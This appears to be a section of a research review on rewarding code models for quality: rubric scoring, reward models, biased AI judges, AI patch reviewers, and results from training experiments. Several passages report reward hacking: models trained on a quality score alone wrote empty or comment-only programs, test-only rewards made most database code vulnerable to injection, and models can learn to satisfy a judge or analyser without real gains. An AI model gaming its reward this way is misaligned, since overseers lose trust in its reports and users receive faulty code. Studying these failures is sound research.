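Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that adding up points can give very different attempts the same total. Under the invoice rubric without blockers, Version A scores 6. So does a program that sends the name safely and calls the helper but has poor naming and crashes when there are no invoices. Their alternative comes from the statistics of exams, where some questions say more about a student's ability than others. In its standard form, the model gives each criterion a difficulty b and a sharpness a:

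P(criterion met) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (quality − b)))

Suppose b is 0. With a sharpness of 2, a program of quality 1 meets the criterion 88% of the time and one of quality −1 only 12% of the time, so the result is strong evidence of quality. With a sharpness of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the result is weak evidence. The method estimates an attempt's quality from all its results together. It also selects which criteria to check, which saves money, because checking a million attempts against ten criteria could otherwise take ten million calls to a judge.

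With a small model, this method scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary group-based reinforcement learning across four benchmarks, most of them medical or scientific. It may work less well for code because it assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, while code can be tidy but insecure, like Version A, or clumsy but safe.

### Reward models for more than correctness

A learned judge is a reward model trained on experts' comparisons of programs. It scores new programs without anyone having to write criteria for each task. According to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a January 2026 survey, rewards based on running code still dominated research on software tasks, but preference-based rewards were growing fastest.

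*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) argues that scoring code by running it limits what a model can be trained on. Most real code depends on other files and services, so it can't run by itself, and someone has to supply the tests. If a language model writes those tests, they may be wrong. A reward model can score code that can't be run, in any language it has learned.

They collected more than 350,000 pairs of programs covering five criteria: functional correctness, running time, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. To find pairs, they searched GitHub for merged changes to a single file, assuming that developers preferred the code after the change. This yields far more data than hiring raters, which is what NVIDIA did. However, nobody was asked to compare the two versions, and a change can mix a real improvement with unrelated edits, as He and Vechev found in collections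 of security repairs.

The single-file limit also leaves out some of what maintainers know. If a developer replaced Version B with Version C, the pair would show 40 lines reduced to one call to a helper in another file. A reward model trained without that file might learn that shorter code is better, which is true here but wouldn't be for a permission check.

Paul and colleagues also built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages and used it to test more than 50 existing reward models. These models had limited skill at judging anything except correctness. That isn't surprising, because earlier benchmarks of this kind consisted entirely of working and buggy solutions to competition-style problems in Python. Paul and colleagues trained models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the new pairs. Larger ones did better, and what they learned carried over well between programming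 languages. A developer can choose which of the five criteria a score should cover.

Separate results for each criterion matter because overall accuracy can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 5% of the pairs in a benchmark depend on security, and a reward model ranks 90% of the other pairs correctly. If it also ranks 90% of the security pairs correctly, its overall accuracy is 90%. If it usually ranks the vulnerable program higher and gets only 20% of the security pairs right, its overall accuracy is still 86.5%.

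### Showing the judge a running program

Developers can also ask a general language model which of two programs is better, without training it on preferences. Zhuo and colleagues built a test of such judges, called BigCodeReward, from the about 4,700 conversations on their public website that users had voted on. A judge does well if it picks the program that the human voter picked. They tested judges with and without showing them the results of running the code, such as a screenshot of the web page.

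Proprietary and open models showed no obvious difference as judges, and most judges became substantially more reliable when they could see the results of running the code. The voters had watched the programs run before choosing, so a judge that sees only the text lacks the information they based their choice on. Many of the requests were for websites, games and diagrams, where a screenshot shows a great deal, but a screenshot wouldn't help a judge tell Version A from Version C.

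### How well judges agree with people

Evidence on readability is less encouraging. Kadam cites the CoReEval benchmark, on which language models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. An older statistical model, based on measurable features of the code, reached 0.31 for Java.

Some of that weakness could come from noise in the human ratings, because people disagree about readability. If half of the variation in the ratings were noise, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.71. Correcting for that would raise the Java figure to about 0.35 and the Python figure to 0.03, so noise alone can't explain results this low. Kadam's summary doesn't name the models that produced the scores, and newer models may do better.

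Judges also react to things that shouldn't matter. Kadam describes a study by Moon and colleagues in which every judge changed its scores after superficial edits, such as renaming variables or adding comments, even when told to write tests first. Other studies he reviews found that judges favour a program because of its position in the pair, or change their verdict on identical code when the prompt contains a hint. Judges also prefer longer explanations of code, while developers prefer shorter ones.

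A small bias of this kind may hardly affect a benchmark ranking, but it can have a large effect in training because the advantage formula divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a model makes 16 equally good attempts, and the judge adds 0.01 to the score of the only one with an extra comment. That attempt gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as if it were the only one that worked. Developers can average out position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. To reduce bias from superficial edits, they could rename the variables and strip the comments before scoring, although that would also hide bad naming from a judge that is supposed to notice it.

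### AI reviewers

Companies want AI reviewers for everyday code review as well as for training. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which the time spent reviewing each pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

The best-known early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2024 to write critiques of ChatGPT's code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs and described each one as if they had just found it in a review, so OpenAI knew what a good critique should mention. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. That figure measures preference rather than accuracy, and a reader may prefer a critique simply because it lists more problems. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. When people and the model worked together, they caught about as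 many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. These results come from models that are now far out of date.

In November 2026, Shen and colleagues tested current models on the 90 Django patches mentioned earlier. All 90 had passed the benchmark's original tests, but the researchers counted 55 as wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The reviewers had the bug report and the repository, and could write and run their own tests. They had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix.

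| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

The best setting still accepted 45% of the wrong patches. If one patch in six is wrong, as among the passing Django patches in the study's data, 83% are correct without any reviewer, compared with 91% of the patches that Opus would accept at high effort. That improvement is useful, but the reviewer isn't reliable enough to decide which patches to accept.

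At these rates, however, Opus at high effort could review a million attempts for about $120,000, and Haiku at high effort for about $8,000, compared with the $16.7 million estimated earlier for experts. Reviews of larger changes would cost more.

How badly the reviewers did depends on whether the patches were labelled correctly. Opus at high effort accepted 17 of the 32 wrong patches whose failing test may check more than the bug report requires, and 8 of the other 23. The bug report clearly required the tested behaviour in only six cases. Opus accepted one of those six patches, but six are too few to establish a rate.

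Across all the settings, the reviewers accepted a wrong patch 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, the comments described the defect that the failing test checks, but the reviewer judged that it didn't matter enough to reject the patch. Sometimes that judgment may have been right, because a project might not care about that case. A maintainer could say whether it mattered, but the reviewer had only the bug report and the code.

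Knowing the official fix didn't help the reviewer catch wrong patches. When Shen and colleagues gave Opus only the bug reports, it reproduced every new line of the official fix for 38 of 67 issues, so it had probably seen those fixes in training. Reviews that relied on a remembered fix accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% for other reviews. The reviewer may have accepted patches that looked like the fix it remembered, but harder bugs could also explain the difference.

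For training, it matters most whether the reviewers' mistakes repeat. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches again, it gave the same verdict every time. Adding a different model helps less than it would if the two models caught wrong patches independently. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. Independent reviewers would have had about 14 of those rejections in common, but these two had 22. Together they caught 34 wrong patches and missed 21. A coding model rewarded for getting past both reviewers would be rewarded for wrong patches like those 21.

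The study covered one Python project, and only the Opus part had a plan registered in advance. Its first two authors work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses this kind of reviewer, though the results don't make such reviewers look good. The reviewers were also told to reject patches only for functional faults, so the study didn't measure how well these models judge security or maintainability. Shen and colleagues mention one earlier result on security, in which a judge was right about deliberately deceptive patches only 55.4% of the time on average.

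### Whether experts are still needed

The case for replacing experts is stronger than these error rates suggest. A judge only has to be better than the raters developers could hire, who disagree about maintainability and often forget to look for security flaws. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had merged, while Opus rejected only 2 of 35 correct patches, although the maintainers were also judging quality. AI reviewers are cheap and available at any hour, and newer models will probably miss less. Ideally, a test or a working attack would confirm their findings.

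Someone still has to find out how often the judge is wrong. Shen and colleagues, for example, used language models to recheck the labels, decide what the bug reports required and classify the reviewers' comments. They recommend that people check labels of this kind before anyone treats them as the truth. A second model used to check the judge will miss any errors the two share. When the right answer depends on what a project's maintainers want, as with the Matplotlib patch, the judge's answer is only a guess until a maintainer decides.

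Researchers could settle much of this by training two copies of the same coding model with the same AI judge. Experts would regularly check a sample of the judge's verdicts on one copy and correct the judge, while nobody would check the other copy's judge after training began. Maintainers who hadn't taken part would then review both models' code without knowing which model wrote it, and security specialists would attack it. If both models did equally well, the experts' checks would add little once the judge was working. If the unchecked judge's approval rate kept rising while the maintainers' didn't, the model would have learned to satisfy the judge. Some of the code should be reviewed by more than one maintainer, since no judge can be expected to agree with maintainers more than they agree with each other.

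Experts can check a learned judge in much less time than they would need to rate all the code themselves. To estimate the share of wrong patches the judge accepts, with a margin of error of five percentage points, they would need about 380 wrong patches. If one patch in six is wrong, they would have to examine about 2,300 patches, which would take roughly 380 hours at ten minutes each. Repeating the check ten times as the coding model changes would take 3,800 hours, or just over 2% of the time needed to rate a million attempts. This estimate is valid only if experts recognise wrong patches. They often miss security flaws, so to check a judge on security, developers would do better to plant known vulnerabilities in some of the code and count how many the judge finds.

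## What training on quality signals has achieved

A judge that agrees with experts is useful for training only if the trained model writes better code. As Kadam's review showed, few published studies have trained models directly on human judgements. Most researchers train on automated signals and check the results with tests, attacks or, less often, human raters.

These experiments use different models and benchmarks, so comparing their percentages won't show which method is best. It also matters who measured each improvement and whether they used the same tool that supplied the reward.

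### Feedback from students

In Wong and Tan's crowd-feedback experiment, ten students marked the faulty lines in programs written by coding models as part of their coursework. Wong and Tan describe the students as ranging from beginners to experts, but they judged this by performance in earlier courses, so "expert" here means a strong student.

For each of 17 open models, the largest with 15 billion parameters, the students annotated programs for 15 LeetCode problems. Each model was then trained with reinforcement learning, and its reward was the share of lines rated correct in the weighted vote. Afterwards the models were tested on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of short Python problems.

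The average share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by 0.2 percentage points on each set. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the gain there was about a third of a problem. Eight of the 17 models improved on HumanEval, and more than half of the total gain came from one weak model, InCoder-6B, which went from 7.0% to 8.6%. No copy was trained on a different reward for comparison, so even this small gain may not have come from the feedback. The experiment didn't measure security or maintainability.

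### Repairs checked by hand

SafeCoder, the masked training method described earlier, makes more use of expert judgement because most of its training pairs are security repairs that He and Vechev inspected by hand. Other researchers have since tested it independently as a baseline for their own methods.

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before and after SafeCoder training.

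| Measure | Before | After SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that CyberSecEval's detector calls safe | 61.5% | 67.9% |
| Programs that CWEval's tests accept as secure | 33.6% | 19.5% |
| HumanEval+ problems solved at the first attempt | 79.9% | 62.1% |

The detector and the tests gave conflicting results for all three models on whether training had made the code safer. Some programs may have failed CWEval's security tests because they no longer worked. The training method, rather than errors in the experts' labels for the repairs, could have caused the lost functionality. Researchers also usually put more effort into tuning their own method than a rival's.

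### Tests alone, quality alone, or both

The advantage formula predicts that a test-based reward will reinforce Version A, the invoice function vulnerable to injection, as strongly as the safe Version C. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a very similar case in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. Their method, REAL, averages two rewards, one for the share of tests a program passes and one for code in which a static analyser finds no defects. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes with REAL, and trained further copies on just one of the two rewards.

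One of their benchmarks, SafeSQL, consists of database tasks in which it is easy to write code vulnerable to SQL injection. It has 339 tasks for training and 85 for testing. The table shows the published percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model, converted to numbers of test tasks.

| Reward | Correct program | No injection detected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55 | 75 | 50 |
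| Tests only | 74 | 5 | 3 |
| Static analyser only | 54 | 85 | 54 |
| Tests and static analyser | 73 | 85 | 73 |

Training on tests alone made the model much better at retrieving the right data, but it also made nearly all its programs open to injection. The two smaller models changed the same way, with the number of programs without a detected injection flaw falling from 46 to 4 for one and from 39 to 7 for the other. This is probably because queries built by joining strings are easier to get right, which is enough for tests to favour them, as in the earlier calculation.

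The drop in security was much smaller on a broader set of security tasks, where the share of the largest model's programs with no detected weakness fell from 39.0% to 34.8%. So test-based training can make code much less secure when the unsafe version is easier to write, but the effect isn't always that large.

In early experiments that rewarded quality alone, the model learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments, which gave the analyser nothing to report. Later models trained only on quality did better, and on SafeSQL the largest wrote almost as many correct programs as before training. But the smallest model's success rate on a set of algorithm problems fell from 19.7% to 4.4%.

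With both rewards, the largest model wrote only one fewer correct SafeSQL program than it did when trained on tests alone. But the same analyser supplied the reward and measured the result, so a perfect security score means only that this analyser found no problems. Yao and colleagues also tried replacing the analyser with security tests as the reward. The copies trained with the analyser scored better on the analyser's measure, as expected given that overlap. They also passed more functional tests, which the overlap can't explain.

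For maintainability, they used MyPy, a static analyser that checks whether a Python program states and uses its data types consistently. The share of the largest model's programs that passed rose from 15.8% to 92.3%, and the model solved as many problems as the copy trained on tests alone. Much of this gain probably came from learning to write type annotations. These help the next developer, but MyPy would accept a copied helper like the one in Version B if its types were right.

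### A quality score that people checked

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, asked people whether an LLM wrote better code after training on an automated quality score. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt with others at the same problem. Their reward weighted correct formatting at 0.2, the share of tests passed at 0.3 and the quality score at 0.5.

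The quality score came from several static analysers, including Pylint, Bandit and MyPy, along with some checks they wrote themselves. Each finding has a weight, from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical problem:

quality score = 1 ÷ (1 + total weight of all findings)

Researchers used a quality score to train three small models on 200 Python problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro had helped generate, and compared each model with a copy trained without the score.

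| Model | Quality score, without and with quality reward | Correctness, without and with quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766, 0.878 | 0.567, 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859, 0.894 | 0.601, 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791, 0.864 | 0.305, 0.217 |

The paper concludes that quality improved without any loss of correctness, but the OLMo model lost more than a quarter of its correctness score.

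Human annotators then compared 159 pairs of programs from the two Qwen models, shown in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred the quality-trained model's program in 78.6% of the pairs (95% confidence interval: 71.6% to 84.3%). Among the experiments covered here, this is the best evidence that training on an automated quality score can produce code that people prefer.

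The comparison is weaker evidence about expert judgement. The paper calls the annotators experts, but its main text doesn't give their number or background. They clicked on the program they thought was higher quality. In a published example, the quality-trained model left out an unused import, added type annotations and handled empty input first, all of which a reader can see at a glance. The quality-trained Qwen model also passed more tests, so annotators may sometimes have preferred its programs because they worked. The comparison can't show whether the code became more secure.

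The formula for the quality score also penalizes the first findings in a program much more than later ones. One low-severity finding, with a weight of 1, halves the score of an otherwise clean program. This lowers the total reward by 0.25, almost as much as failing every test. In a program that already has ten such findings, adding a critical one, such as an injection vulnerability, lowers the quality score only from 0.09 to 0.05, though an expert would probably consider the vulnerability just as important in untidy code. Dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies the small difference in score if every attempt is messy, but not if some attempts are clean.

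### A reward model for vulnerabilities

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to recognise vulnerable code, using labelled samples drawn largely from real security fixes. Their reward therefore indirectly reflects some expert judgement from the developers who found and fixed the flaws. They used GPT-4.1 to generate explanations of why samples were vulnerable or safe.

The finished reward model has 8 billion parameters. Given a program and a type of weakness, it predicts whether the program contains that weakness. Across four sets of labelled code, it detected 81.2% of the vulnerable samples, but only 59.4% of its warnings were correct. GPT-4.1 detected 75.9%, with about the same share of false warnings.

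The coding models were then trained on 24,000 requests likely to lead to insecure code. These requests had no functional tests, so programs earned more reward if they resembled the model's original answer in length and structure. An attempt less than half as long as the original lost points, which discouraged empty programs. This is a crude check on functionality, because a program can keep the same length and structure and still return the wrong results.

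The main result is an "effective safety rate", which scores secure programs by how well they work and scores insecure programs zero. On CyberSecEval, a rule-based detector checked security and a language model judged functionality. On CWEval, tests checked both.

| Model | CyberSecEval, before and after | CWEval, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 21.0%, 25.8% | 19.0%, 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 26.5%, 29.5% | 30.4%, 34.3% |
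| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.0%, 37.3% | 32.9%, 34.3% |

The paper reports an improvement of about 10% relative to the starting rates, which is an average gain of about 3 percentage points. The gain was 4.4 points on CyberSecEval but only 1.5 on CWEval, or about two of its 119 tasks.

Still, the models became more secure without a general loss of ability. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved slightly more HumanEval+ problems after training, whereas SafeCoder had lowered its score by almost 18 points. When Wu and colleagues removed only the vulnerability reward, that model lost nearly all of its gain in safety. A reward model can therefore be useful in training even when four in ten of its warnings are wrong.

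### Corrected programs or preference pairs

Developers can use an expert's correction as a demonstration or in a preference pair, and Yin and colleagues compared what models learn from each. They trained six models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, in three separate ways: fine-tuning on the preferred programs alone, DPO on the pairs, and fine-tuning followed by DPO.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* used tests and software tools, not human raters, to choose the preferred programs. It created the security pairs by inserting vulnerabilities into working solutions. Pylint separated programs with code smells (signs of poor structure or style) from those without, and another tool measured cyclomatic complexity. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the six models.

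| Measure | Before | Fine-tuning | DPO | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs rated secure | 70.2–77.4% | 84.2–90.3% | 71.9–80.9% | 84.7–91.2% |
| Working programs without smells | 75.6–85.7% | 90.1–96.6% | 74.6–84.9% | 88.4–95.4% |
| Working programs simpler than a reference solution | 10.0–45.7% | 96.2–100% | 35.0–68.9% | 97.1–100% |

Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. It raised the security rate by 12.8 to 16.6 points, while DPO alone raised it by 0.6 to 3.5. Adding DPO after fine-tuning changed the rate by less than one point in either direction.

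If this also held for experts' judgements, it would be worth paying an expert to repair a program rather than just choose between two. But the small fine-tuned models were also learning from much stronger ones, because many of the candidate solutions came from coding models with 32 to 34 billion parameters. Expert corrections might not provide this advantage, since an expert's repair of a model's own program would change only a few lines. Different DPO settings might also have narrowed the gap.

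### The October 2026 re-evaluation

Most of these experiments compare a trained model with the same model before training. Kadam's controlled re-evaluation also compares every technique with best-of-n sampling, the method described earlier in which an untrained model writes several programs and static analysers pick the best. All were allowed the same number of model calls per task.

The re-evaluation covered ten techniques and four models. He could train only open models, and chose two from Google's Gemma 4 family. One is a dense 31-billion-parameter model, which uses all its weights for every token. The other is a mixture-of-experts model of similar total size, which uses only some of its weights for each token. He trained each with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

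By the analysers' own counts, reinforcement learning cut maintainability issues by 13.6 per thousand lines for the dense model and 14.9 for the other, compared with a single attempt by the untrained model. Best-of-four sampling cut them by 7 to 8 per thousand lines on the open models without any training. With four calls each, the trained models had 2.5 to 6.7 fewer issues per thousand lines than best-of-four sampling produced.

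The advantage mostly disappeared on measures that didn't come from the analysers. The table compares the trained models with best-of-four sampling and counts only differences larger than the 95% margin of error.

| Method | Cognitive complexity | LLM judge | CWEval | BaxBench | Human rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | no clear difference | better on one model | no clear difference | no clear difference | +0.05 |
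| DPO | no clear difference | worse on one model | no clear difference | no clear difference | +0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning | no clear difference | better on one model | no clear difference | no clear difference | +0.07 |

Of the 24 comparisons on the four automated measures, 21 were within the margin of error. The human ratings combine both models and have a margin of about 0.26, so none of the three differences is distinguishable from zero. A modest benefit is still possible, because the result for reinforcement learning is compatible with an improvement of up to a third of a point.

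The effect on correctness is less clear. On HumanEval+, the trained versions of the dense model scored 7.7 to 10.6 percentage points lower than the untrained model did in a single attempt. The untrained model had already solved 96% of the problems, perhaps because some of them were in its training data, so training had little room to improve the score. On programming contests held after the models' training data ended, no technique made a clear difference.

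Best-of-n sampling solved fewer HumanEval+ problems on both Gemma models as the number of samples grew, presumably because the analysers sometimes ranked a tidy but incorrect program above a correct one.

### Sixty-six published techniques on one model

Kadam then tested 66 published techniques on the dense Gemma model. Ten were training methods, and for each of these he retrained the model with the inventors' data or their recipe for making it. Only one of the 66 techniques beat best-of-n sampling on its main target by more than the margin of error, and chance alone would produce about two such results. Another 22 were clearly worse than best-of-n sampling.

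As with SafeCoder, detectors and tests gave conflicting results on security. Of the 29 techniques meant to improve security, 23 produced fewer detector warnings than best-of-n sampling, but only six produced a larger share of programs that passed CWEval's tests for both function and security.

This comparison may understate the benefit of training, because nearly all the trained models made one call per task while best-of-n sampling averaged just over four. Seven of the ten training methods beat a single attempt by the untrained model on every measure of their target. Three of the ten beat best-of-two sampling, and none beat the four-call version. These counts ignore the margin of error. A company that serves millions of requests could reasonably prefer paying once for training to paying for extra samples on every request, especially when each attempt is a long agent run.

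### How far to trust the re-evaluation

Kadam, the study's only author, again supplied some of the human ratings. The other main rater and three engineers who checked 114 of the programs were his colleagues. The raters weren't told which technique had produced each program, but they could sometimes have recognised it from the program's style.

The maintainability measures also included programs that failed their tests, so a short, broken program could score as maintainable. The main comparison included only two trained models, both from one family, and used tasks much smaller than the repository changes that maintainers review.

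The largest limitation for this topic is that the training relied on analysers rather than experts. The results show that a model can learn to satisfy analysers without visibly benefiting readers, but they leave open what it would have learned from maintainers' reasons for rejecting a patch or from a security specialist's attacks.

### The missing comparison

None of the experiments described here trained one copy of a model on expert judgements and another on tests at equal cost. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares five rewards, all automated, including one based on Pylint. Yao and colleagues ran the right kind of experiment, comparing tests, a quality signal and a combination of the two on the same models, but their quality signal came from a static analyser.

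A fair test would start with four copies of one current coding model. All would train on the same repository tasks, with the same existing tests and computing time. Three copies would also get 4,400 hours of expert work, worth $440,000 at $100 an hour.

| Copy | What the experts do | What the hours buy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | No additional signal |
| More tests | Write and check further functional tests | 2,200 tasks at two hours each |
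| Comparisons | Choose the better of two working programs, to train a reward model | 8,800 pairs with three raters at ten minutes each |
| Expert checks | Write attack tests and project requirements | 2,200 tasks at two hours each |

The amounts are only examples, but equal budgets matter because the money spent on comparisons could instead pay for better tests. The researchers would have to train each copy more than once, since two runs on identical data can give different results. They should also let the control copy write several programs and pick the best, to see whether training does better than sampling.

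The evaluation could follow the design proposed earlier for testing AI judges. Outside maintainers would do blind reviews of patches from each copy of the model, security specialists would attack the code, and other developers would make further changes to it. If maintainers accepted 35% of one copy's patches and 45% of another's, the researchers would need about 370 patches from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For four copies, that is nearly 1,500 reviews, five times as many as in METR's study.

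If the model copy trained with more tests did as well as the others, developers would have little reason to pay for expert comparisons. If the copy trained with expert checks did best, they should hire experts to write attacks and requirements instead of ranking programs. The comparisons would justify their cost only if maintainers merged more patches from the copy trained on them and its code was at least as hard to attack as the other copies' code.

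The result could also depend on the model's strength. Most of the published experiments used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and Kadam found that stronger models write cleaner and safer code without special training. An expert might have less to correct in a current model's code, or might find only the subtle faults that the tests and analysers missed.
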